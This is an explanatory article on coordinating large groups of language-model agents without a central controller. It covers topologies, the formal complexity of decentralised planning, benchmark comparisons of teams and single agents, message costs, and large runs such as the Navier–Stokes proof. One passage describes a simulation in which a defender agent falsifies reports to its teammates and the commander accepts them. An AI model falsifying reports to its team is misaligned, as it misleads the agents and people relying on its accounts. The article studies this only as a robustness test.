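# Coordinating Large Numbers of Language-Model Agents Without a Central Controller

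## What does it mean to coordinate agents without a central controller?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action (such as running a command, searching the web or sending a message), reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Since about 2023, developers have been running agents in groups, hoping that several will get more done than one, and some groups now have thousands of agents.

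Agents working together need a way to decide who does what. Usually an orchestrator, a single agent or program, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, describes this as one of the most widely used designs. The orchestrator it describes also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Coordination is decentralised when the agents make such decisions among themselves instead of leaving them to an orchestrator.

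### What one agent can know about another

By default, an agent knows very little about what the other agents are doing. A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. An agent's window holds its instructions, its own earlier steps and any messages it has read. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) describe s³, a method for training groups of agents in which every agent has its own history and its own copy of the task's tools. The agents can exchange messages, but they never see each other's reasoning or the results of each other's tool calls. The software adds only a notice to the recipient's window, giving the number of unread messages and who sent them. The recipient has to call a tool to read the messages, and it may choose not to.

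Two copies of the same model can therefore have different information about the same job. If one finds out that a test fails because of a missing library, the other will have to discover this for itself unless it is told. But each message takes up room in the recipient's context window that it could have used for its own work.

### Stars, chains, meshes and message boards

A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a star, all the other agents communicate only with a central agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic's Research feature has this shape, with a lead agent that draws up a strategy and launches subagents to search in parallel. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, so the last agent receives only the information that was kept along the way.

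In a full mesh, every agent can message every other agent. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, count n(n − 1) messages per round when each of n agents takes in a reply from every other, which makes 90 messages for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. A message board replaces these messages with one place where any agent can post and read, so a hundred agents need only a hundred posts a round. If every agent reads every post, though, the amount of reading is the same as before, so the saving depends on reading selectively. In DeLM, the system that Mao and colleagues built around such a board, an agent that checks the board gets short summaries of whatever is new since it last looked, and it fetches the files behind them only if it needs them.

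Topology does not determine whether one agent is in charge of the others. A system with a board can have a controlling agent that reads the board and assigns jobs, and Mao and colleagues class such systems as centralised. In s³, any agent can message any other, and one can become a leader that collects results and directs the rest without being appointed.

### A matter of degree

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) represent decentralisation with a parameter, d, that runs from 0 to 1. At d = 0, the whole request goes to a controller that plans the work, picks workers, reviews their results and sends work back to be redone. At d = 1, the request goes to a network of agents, and whichever agent holds the task chooses to carry it out, split it or forward it. In between, a coordinator cuts the request into units and sends each one at random to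 the controller or the network. Up to d = 0.5, the units are small and each has a probability of 2d of going to the network. Above 0.5, the units are larger and the probability is 2d − 1. So d = 0.3 and d = 0.8 both send about 60% of the units to the network, but at 0.8 each unit leaves more for the network to decide.

They tried fifteen settings of the dial with five agents on reasoning problems. In five of six test conditions, some intermediate setting had a higher average accuracy than both ends, but no one setting was best everywhere. This is weaker evidence for intermediate settings than it seems, because there were thirteen of them and only two endpoints, with two or three runs of each, and the best of thirteen noisy averages will often beat two others by luck. Every intermediate setting also still relies on a central coordinator to divide the work and combine the answers.

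A single number also doesn't show which decisions have moved away from the central controller. Asking about each decision separately is more informative, as is done here for three systems: the coding tool Claude Code when its main agent uses subagents, DeLM, and s³.

| Who decides... | Claude Code with subagents | DeLM | s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| who does which part? | The main agent | Agents claim items from a shared queue; the first claim wins | The agents, by message, if they divide the work at all |
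| what to communicate? | Mainly the main agent, which relays progress | Each agent, under written guidance on when to post and read | Each agent |
| whether work is good enough? | The main agent | Each agent checks its own solution and posts defects it finds in shared results | No set reviewer |
| when to stop? | The main agent | Each agent submits its own solution when ready | Each agent, within a token limit; in a search task, the first success ends the run for all |

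Claude Code with subagents is near the centralised end and s³ is near the decentralised end. DeLM is close to s³ but has a little more structure, because the first agent to start proposes an initial division of labour and the software enforces the claims. Some cases are mixed, such as the run described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), where around 10,000 agents messaged one another freely within their groups while people chose the problem variants and passed insights between groups.

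Even the most decentralised of these systems has common parts that somebody designed. DeLM's agents all depend on one queue and one log, and the developers of s³ chose its tools, its token limits and the reward they trained it on. The common part can be very simple. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set sixteen agents to work on one codebase without active human intervention. In the simplified version on course slides from UT Austin, an agent claimed a task by writing its name into a file in a shared repository.

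### One owner or many

Some groups consist of many copies of a model that one owner runs for one purpose. The owner can read every log, rewrite every prompt and switch the whole group off. No agent has a reason to cheat another, at least by design. The typical danger is correlated failure, because copies that share a model and a prompt tend to make the same mistake. But agents with the same owner don't necessarily share a goal. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own success instead of the team's, the agents faced a social dilemma that undermined their cooperation.

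Other groups are open networks in which agents serve different people or firms, as when a shopper's agent haggles with a retailer's agent. Nobody can give orders to both, agents may lie, and one participant may pose as many. Older research on distributed systems offers tools for both kinds of group. In Contract Net, from 1980, agents announce tasks and other agents bid for them. Research on Byzantine agreement covers how a group can reach a common decision when some members may behave arbitrarily. How much of this applies to language models depends a good deal on the kind of group.

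### The formal model, and how hard it is

For a team with one goal, the standard mathematical description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, and Jha and colleagues show how the parts correspond to language-model agents:

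- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states the world can be in, including a starting state. In s³ a state covers every agent's private task, history, waiting messages and remaining token budget.
- A is the set of joint actions, one action per agent. For a language model an action is a piece of generated text, which may contain a tool call or a message.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do.
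- R is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ω is the set of joint observations, in which each agent has its own part.
- O gives the probability of each set of observations after the agents have acted.

Each agent needs a policy, a rule that maps everything it has seen and done so far to its next action. The problem is to find the set of policies that earns the team the most reward on average. Because all agents share the reward R, the model fits agents with a single owner. Modeling agents with separate goals requires a stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward.

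The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and gets one of two possible observations after each. Over five steps, its policy must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have more than four quintillion combinations of policies. Over ten steps, the number of policies for a single agent has 308 digits.

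Better algorithms can help only up to a point. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, dating back to 2000) compares three versions of the planning problem over a limited number of steps. With one agent that sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. With one agent that sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With two or more agents that each see something different, it is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

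Their proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from. It uses an enormous grid that must be filled with tiles under rules about which tiles may touch. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square without knowing which square the other got. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies encode the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. A lone agent can summarize its history as probabilities over states, but a team member must also account for what the others have seen and how they will interpret it.

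These results cover the worst case of finding an exactly optimal plan from a complete model, and nobody has T or O for a software project. Restrictions can also make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that the problem is only NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what another experiences. If agents could share everything they saw instantly and without using any resources, the team would be back to the single-agent problem. Messages are therefore the main remedy, but they take up space in the agents' limited context windows.

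### Why anyone does without a controller

Doing without a central controller needs a reason, because having one brings advantages. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lists explicit data flow, less communication and a coherent plan, and adds that people can follow and steer a centrally controlled system more easily.

One problem with a central controller is waiting. Mao and colleagues timed Claude Code on a long programming task and found that its main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for subagents, which could not build on each other's findings until the main agent passed them on. On the same task, four agents in DeLM, their own system, spent 2% of their time waiting. They picked this one task to illustrate DeLM, so it helps explain the bottleneck but is weaker evidence of its usual size. Relaying findings also loses information, because the main agent summarises what it passes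 on.

A controller is also a single point of failure. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) observes that central planning in robot teams removes conflicts but makes the quality of coordination depend entirely on the central model. If that model misreads the task, every worker acts on the same mistake.

Private information is another argument for decentralisation. Jha and colleagues compare a designer's fixed organisation to a centrally planned economy, whose planners could never gather what the people doing the work knew. For software this is only an analogy, since one owner's agents can in principle report everything. The argument is stronger when agents have different owners. A shopper's agent has good reason not to reveal the most its client would pay, and an open network may have no party that all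 the others would accept as controller, in which case the system has to be decentralised.

### What the older theory would ask for

Computer scientists had studied groups of software agents for decades before language models arrived. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that systems of language-model agents are described in that field's vocabulary but lack much of its substance.

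La Malfa and colleagues' most concrete complaint is about asynchrony. In the older theory, agents act at the same time, with no assumption about when each one starts or finishes. A typical problem is that an agent receives new data before it has processed the last batch, and the standard fixes are to store the data or ask the sender to wait. Most language-model systems avoid the problem by having agents take turns or run side by side without interacting. La Malfa and colleagues found 22 papers from 2022 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with asynchronous agents, in a literature that one list put at more than 1,400. They also object to free text as the default medium because it can be ambiguous. "A car is coming" can be news or a warning, whereas older agent languages such as KQML explicitly marked whether a message was information or a request. They also complain that researchers design environments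 around language models and that claims of "emergent" group behaviour mostly rest on anecdote. Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it.

Language models also fit the theory awkwardly. Developers train them mostly in isolation, to answer users, and any cooperation comes from prompts or an orchestrator. They can give different outputs for the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so nobody can guarantee what one will do. They sometimes drift out of their assigned roles; in one early two-agent system, the agents swapped roles by accident or got stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues also cite studies in which models do badly at working out what another agent believes or intends, which is the skill the tiling problem requires. Most of those studies date from 2023, and La Malfa and colleagues concede that other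 researchers read the evidence more favourably. They also raise a practical objection to their whole case, that simple orchestrators and fixed workflows are enough for what people want to build.

Part of the criticism is out of date by late 2026. DeLM and s³ are asynchronous by design, and DeLM's agents label what they post as a finding or a failed approach, a small step towards structured messages. Jha and colleagues train their agents together, as La Malfa and colleagues asked, but they use small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that pool numbers or search mazes. DeLM runs on frontier models, but its agents still follow prompt instructions on when to post and when to read.

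## When do more agents help, and when is a central coordinator better?

If ten agents outperform one, that doesn't show that working together helps, because the ten have also used about ten times as much computing. The fairer baseline is best-of-N, in which N agents work alone on the same task and the best result counts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

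1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 20%, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 67% for five attempts, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. A team of ten that solves 80% of such tasks does four times as well as one agent, but still worse than ten agents that never exchange a message. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

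The token budgets need to match as well. Tokens are the word fragments by which developers measure and pay for a model's work, and messages use them. If communication doubles the number of tokens that ten agents use, the right comparison is with best-of-20.

In practice, best-of-N often does worse than the formula suggests. Something has to pick out the best result, which is easy with a test suite or a proof checker but hard for a business plan. Attempts by copies of one model are also not independent. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts per task solve only about half of the tasks, and more attempts can't raise that above half. Communication could help with the other tasks if agents can combine partial results that are useless on their own.

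### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on a wide range of work. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures. Besides the single agent, they tested:

- independent agents, whose outputs an aggregator joins together at the end
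- a centralised team with an orchestrator
- a decentralised team whose members all debate with one another in rounds
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers

All of them had the same prompts and tools, and the single agent got extra steps to make up for working alone. Here are the averages for five of the benchmarks. The single-agent column gives the share of tasks solved, and the other columns give the change relative to that share.

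| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
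| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, independent agents gained 1.7% and the centralised team lost 19.2%. Across all the tests, using a team changed results by an average of −0.3%.

Judging from the logs, the extremes are probably so far apart because the financial questions divide naturally into separate tasks, while crafting in PlanCraft does not. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the grid and crafts. An orchestrator gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines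 what they find.

Choosing between an orchestrator and a debate among equals mattered much less than choosing whether to use a team at all. On the five benchmarks in the table, centralised and decentralised teams were never more than about five percentage points apart, whereas using a team moved accuracy by up to 28 points in one direction and 40 in the other. The orchestrator's ability also seems to matter less than its workers'. On BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families.

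These results don't show whether the teams would have beaten best-of-N. The independent agents come closest to that baseline, but their aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so a correct answer got no priority over wrong ones. Token use was also unequal, although Kim and colleagues describe every system as having the same allowance of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. By their figures, a single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as a centralised team with almost the same success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in some form.

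### The 45% ceiling and the prediction of winners

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict how well each configuration would do. In it, the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent accuracy)

Accuracy here is in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% of tasks solved. They conclude that more agents do harm above this point. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%.

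Their checks don't show this ceiling to be very robust, although they call it their most robust finding. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so 260 configurations contain less information than 260 independent results would. Once they allow for this, the results still support a positive coefficient on single-agent accuracy by itself, which means only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also find easier. The results no longer support an interaction between accuracy and the number of agents, which is what a ceiling consists of. The two benchmarks they added later provide better evidence. The 45% rule was right for 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark, though each benchmark had only 20 tasks. WorkBench is an exception, since the decentralised team gained a little there even though a single agent already scored 63%. It seems safe to say that a team has less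 to add when one agent already does well, but not that the turning point is at 45%.

The regression picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a prediction based only on the model's capability. However, those configurations came from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting, and the regression predicted success rates poorly on an entirely new benchmark. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a blog post about the earlier version, reported 180 configurations on four benchmarks and an R² of 0.513, so the regression accounted for about half of the variation in performance. With two more benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373. A simpler regression that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents gets 0.360, so the measurements of how the agents coordinated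 explain almost no additional variation.

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), a study of agents that operate laboratory microscopes, had a similar problem. A model that predicted which agent set-ups would pass looked promising, but its most useful input was which test the agent was taking, so it had mostly learned which tests were hard. Teams had no consistent advantage over single agents in that study either, and they generally needed more tokens and time.

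Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2025, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models solve more of these tasks alone, so a team has less to add on the same benchmarks. Newer models can also attempt much longer jobs, and trials of a few thousand tokens provide little evidence about those.

### What each agent gets to see

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, seems at first to make the case against coordinators. The experiment comprised more than 25,000 task runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents, under eight protocols, four of which the paper reports in detail:

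- Coordinator: one agent assigns roles and the others work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents act in a fixed order. Each reads everything its predecessors have produced, then chooses a role or sits out.
- Broadcast: all agents announce the role they intend to take, then decide after reading the announcements.
- Shared: all agents act at once, knowing only who took which role in earlier tasks.

With eight agents running a small model, Sequential scored 0.724 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared, the fully autonomous protocol, 0.503. Sequential beat Shared by 44%, and Coordinator beat it by 27%. Sequential's lead over Coordinator was a more modest 13%, and it was similar, at 12 to 14%, with sixteen agents and three stronger models. Even Sequential is not fully self-organised, because the experimenter fixes the order of the agents.

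Sequential and Coordinator differ in what agents can see as well as in who decides. The last of sixteen agents in a sequence has read fifteen finished contributions, while a coordinator's workers cannot see one another's work. A single agent working through a task in sixteen steps also reads everything done so far. Dochkina's comparison doesn't include a single agent, so Sequential's advantage may come entirely from seeing the full history rather than from having sixteen agents. Sequential is also slow, because each agent must wait for all the earlier ones.

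The tasks were synthetic, such as planning a company's move to a new security architecture, and another language model graded the answers. Dochkina notes that such graders may favour long answers. On the simplest tasks, quality stayed at about 0.96 as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. This shows that quality need not drop in large groups, but the extra agents did not improve it either. The 256-agent groups cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of their agents took no part. Groups of 32 and 64 agents scored 0.61 on the hardest tasks, which left plenty of room to improve, but the 256-agent runs did not include those tasks.

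How a task is divided can matter more than who controls the agents. Peng and colleagues compared systems using a setting d that runs from 0 (a central controller) to 1 (a network of agents). On a collection of reasoning puzzles, the controller scored 21.7% and the network 95.3%. At d = 0.0001 the score was already 75.0%, although practically all the work still went to the controller. The difference from d = 0 was that a coordinator first cut each request into small units and then combined the answers. Dividing requests also helped the network on a benchmark called SMFR, where it scored 4.2% when it received whole requests and 29.5% at d = 0.9999, when it received nearly all the same work in pieces.

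Peng and colleagues do not claim that mixing central and decentralised control causes the gains. On one exam benchmark, the best of their intermediate settings sent every unit to the network, and on SMFR the best one sent almost every unit to the controller. The network's high score on the puzzle collection may also be inflated, because the agents had practised on other puzzles from it.

### Lost messages and false reports

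A central coordinator must be able to receive reports and send orders. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested what happens when these messages don't get through. In its simulation, four defenders guard a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and a language model chooses tasks for each side once a second. The paper compared three kinds of defending team. In the commander team, one defender's model assigns everyone's tasks. In the consensus team, each defender bids for tasks, and an auction algorithm passes bids around until each task has one winner. The independent team uses the same bids without the auction, so each defender takes the task it rates highest.

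Over 240 episodes per team, excluding those with false reports, intruders got through in 15% of episodes against the consensus team, 29% against the independent team and 32% against the commander. The auction prevented duplicated work when the network was intact. Under that condition, two defenders of the independent team were working on the same task in 68% of checks, while defenders of the consensus team never were.

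The commander hardly ever duplicated work, and it left known intruders unpursued about as rarely as the consensus team did. But it almost never sent agents to look for intruders. Only 16 of its 39,077 assignments were for scouting. This is a weakness in the model's planning that a central planner need not have.

When the network got worse, the commander suffered most:

| Change in breach rate compared with an intact network | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
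|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 points | 0 | +8 |
| One defender falsifies reports | +12 | +5 | +3 |
| Limited radio range | +18 | −2 | +12 |

Each figure comes from 60 episodes, so these numbers are rough. Of the commander's three increases, only the one for limited radio range has a 95% interval that excludes zero (+1 to +36). The explanation is still plausible, because under limited range only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, whereas a defender in the consensus team that loses contact can still act on its own bids.

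The consensus team's results depended on its bidding formula as well as on decentralisation. The researchers wrote the formula, and each model could only choose among prepared adjustments to it. When they let the same cheap model set the formula's weights, the consensus team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%, well above the commander's. The commander did much better with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Intruders got past it in 8 of 60 episodes on an intact network and 4 of 60 with false reports, compared with 15 and 22 with the cheap model. A capable commander with working radios may be as good as the auction, but whether it would cope with a short radio range is unknown.

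### Where the findings really conflict

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "decentralised". Kim and colleagues use it for a debate in which every agent hears every other agent. In Dochkina's Shared protocol, agents choose simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices. Ullah and colleagues assign tasks through an auction, run by an algorithm outside the language models. A coordinator beat the Shared protocol but lost to the auction. These results are compatible, because agents that cannot see one another's choices duplicate work, and the auction is designed to prevent that.

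Differences in budget also help explain the conflicting findings on group size. Kim and colleagues gave every team the same small total budget and found that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. Dochkina, whose budget grew with the group, saw no decline up to 256 agents.

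Evidence conflicts on whether a central agent stops errors or spreads them. Kim and colleagues estimated from their logs how much extra work coordination failures caused, which they call error amplification. Relative to a single agent, it was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. They credit the orchestrator with catching mistakes before they reach the final answer. But Ullah and colleagues' commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of the 60 episodes with a dishonest defender.

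Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in what the central agent can check. An orchestrator can compare the figures in two financial analyses, but a commander cannot see the intruder whose position a distant teammate reports. The commander's judgement seems to matter too, since the stronger commander got good results. The numbers on both sides are uncertain. The interval for the commander's increase under false reports runs from −4 to +27 points. Counted by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the error amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the regression included other measures of coordination.

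### Larger groups on longer jobs

The experiments discussed so far gave agents short tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared about 27 million tokens. That is 600,000 per agent, more than a hundred times what Kim and colleagues allowed a whole team. Every agent had the same instruction, its own virtual machine and access to a common forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

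The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many per million tokens (9.9 against 3.2). However, the separate agents had instructions to look in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the group's findings came from elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability.

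So the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to search where bugs were easiest to find. Anthropic doesn't report the best-of-N comparison, which would have given 45 agents the same freedom but no forum. The forum may still have helped, since agents in the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, which is a good reason to run both kinds of search.

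Searching for vulnerabilities suits a loose group because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game, where the parts depend on one another. It prompted some groups to treat one agent as chief executive and take assignments from it. It gave other groups prescribed team roles, and told the rest only to form teams. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases.

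How well the agents worked together depended heavily on the model. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got its changes merged. At least in this experiment, appointing a leader by prompt did not make up for a model that coordinated badly.

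### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows about scale

In the largest success so far, announced in September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts smooth and at rest to develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Lean, a proof checker, then confirmed the result.

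Agents could communicate only within their own group, and people did much of the coordination between groups. OpenAI's staff gave groups different versions of the problem. Two versions required a proof that solutions stay smooth, and two required a disproof. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

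The run shows that thousands of agents can work for days on one very hard problem and produce a correct result, but not that they succeeded because they had no orchestrator, or even because they talked to one another. OpenAI has published no comparison with the same model working under an orchestrator or in isolation, and other factors could explain the success. The model was new and much more capable than any OpenAI had released, and staff switched to a further-trained version during the run. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a singularity out of an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions. The agents still had to make that strategy work with a smooth external force.

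Best-of-N sampling could explain much of the success here, because Lean can identify a correct proof among any number of failed attempts. If an agent working alone had a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. If its chance were one in a million, that figure would fall to about 1%, and sharing partial results would probably have been essential. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which estimate is closer to the true chance. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own work, but a single message can contain a lemma that all the other agents need.

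Testing whether the messages helped would be expensive at this scale. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing costs at several million dollars, and Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. It would be cheaper to rerun the search on the Euler problem, which took a hundredth as many agents, with the messages switched off.

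## What must agents tell one another, and what does it cost?

Agents that search for the same thing can manage without messages, because any one of them may succeed alone. Agents do need to communicate when each holds information that the others lack. Suppose a hundred agents have each read the accounts of a different branch office and must work out how much the whole company earned. Some agent has to collect all hundred figures, and adding more agents that work alone doesn't help.

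### The chance of collecting everything

Jha and colleagues give a simple formula for how hard this is. Each of N agents holds one piece of information, and q is the probability that a given piece gets from its owner to a given recipient. For a transfer to succeed, the owner has to send the piece, and the recipient has to read the message and record it correctly. A recipient needs N − 1 successful transfers. If they are independent, the recipient has everything with probability

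q^(N−1)

It may be enough for any one agent to have the full set. The chance that at least one does can't exceed the sum of the agents' separate chances, so the group's chance is at most

min(1, N·q^(N−1))

N grows steadily while q^(N−1) shrinks exponentially, so this upper bound eventually falls towards zero for any fixed q below 1. With 100 agents and q = 0.99, a given recipient has everything with probability 0.37. With q = 0.9, that probability is about 0.00003, and the probability for the whole group is at most 0.003.

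At q = 0.99, the upper limit on the chance that some agent has the full set is 1, so it rules nothing out. The actual chance depends on why transfers fail. If recipients miss messages independently of one another, some agent will almost certainly have the full set. If transfers fail because owners never send their pieces, every other agent misses those pieces, and the chance drops to 74%. It is much harder for every agent to get the full set, because all 9,900 transfers must succeed. Even q = 0.9999 gives only a 37% chance of that.

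If a recipient can request each missing piece up to two more times, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, q rises to 99.9% and the recipient's chance of getting a full set rises from 0.003% to 91%. To ask again, the recipient has to know which pieces are missing. Each of the other N − 1 agents either has or hasn't sent its piece, which, as Jha and colleagues note, makes 2^(N−1) possible combinations. That is 8 combinations with four agents and 32,768 with sixteen, so agents need a general rule, such as waiting for messages from N − 1 different senders. Even the agents that Jha and colleagues trained on this kind of task struggled in groups of sixteen.

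### What the messages cost

When every agent broadcasts once, the N(N − 1) deliveries of a full mesh soon become expensive to read. Here is what one such round costs if a message is 100 tokens long:

| Agents | Deliveries | Tokens each agent reads | Tokens the group reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 240 | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 10,000 | about 100 million | about 1 million | about 10 billion |

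A hundred agents can run a few rounds of this, but with 10,000 agents a single round would fill a million-token context window, leaving no room for work. The 2.7 million messages of the Navier–Stokes run would not have fitted in any one agent's window either.

Large groups therefore have to limit what each agent reads, and one way is to form subgroups. Suppose 10,000 agents form 100 subgroups of 100. Everyone broadcasts within their own subgroup, one member of each subgroup sends a summary to the other 99 representatives, and each representative sends its subgroup a digest of what it received. This takes about 1 million deliveries, a hundredth of the original number, but each summary replaces a hundred messages.

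How much information a summary loses depends on the question. Agents can find the largest number in the whole group from the largest in each subgroup, but they can't work out a company's median salary from the medians of its departments. In open-ended work, whoever writes the summary often can't tell which details will matter to an agent in another subgroup. Selective reading has a similar weakness, because an agent that decides from a title whether to open a message can skip one whose importance is clear only from the full text.

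Sending more messages doesn't guarantee better results either. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of group tasks such as construction and trading, compared four models. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages per task, 44 on average, but had the third-highest success rate, 36%. DeepSeek R1-70B's agents typically sent their first message in round 5, while the other models' agents started in round 1 or 2, and the delay probably hurt its results. The models also differ in general ability, so these figures can't isolate the effect of messaging.

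### Passing messages through a network

Agents that can message only a few neighbours read less, but information then has to travel through other agents. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested how well language models handle this, using five classic problems from distributed computing:

- Colouring: each agent picks one of a fixed number of groups, and no two neighbours may pick the same one.
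- Matching: neighbours pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbours.
- Vertex cover: the agents choose coordinators so that every link has one at one end or both, with no coordinator to spare.
- Leader election: exactly one agent declares itself leader.
- Consensus: all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.

Each agent knows how many agents there are and the names of its neighbours. In every round, all agents write messages to their neighbours at the same time, and the messages arrive in the next round. Leader election and consensus run for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents, which is enough for information to cross the network and come back. A run counts as solved only if the agents' answers are jointly correct.

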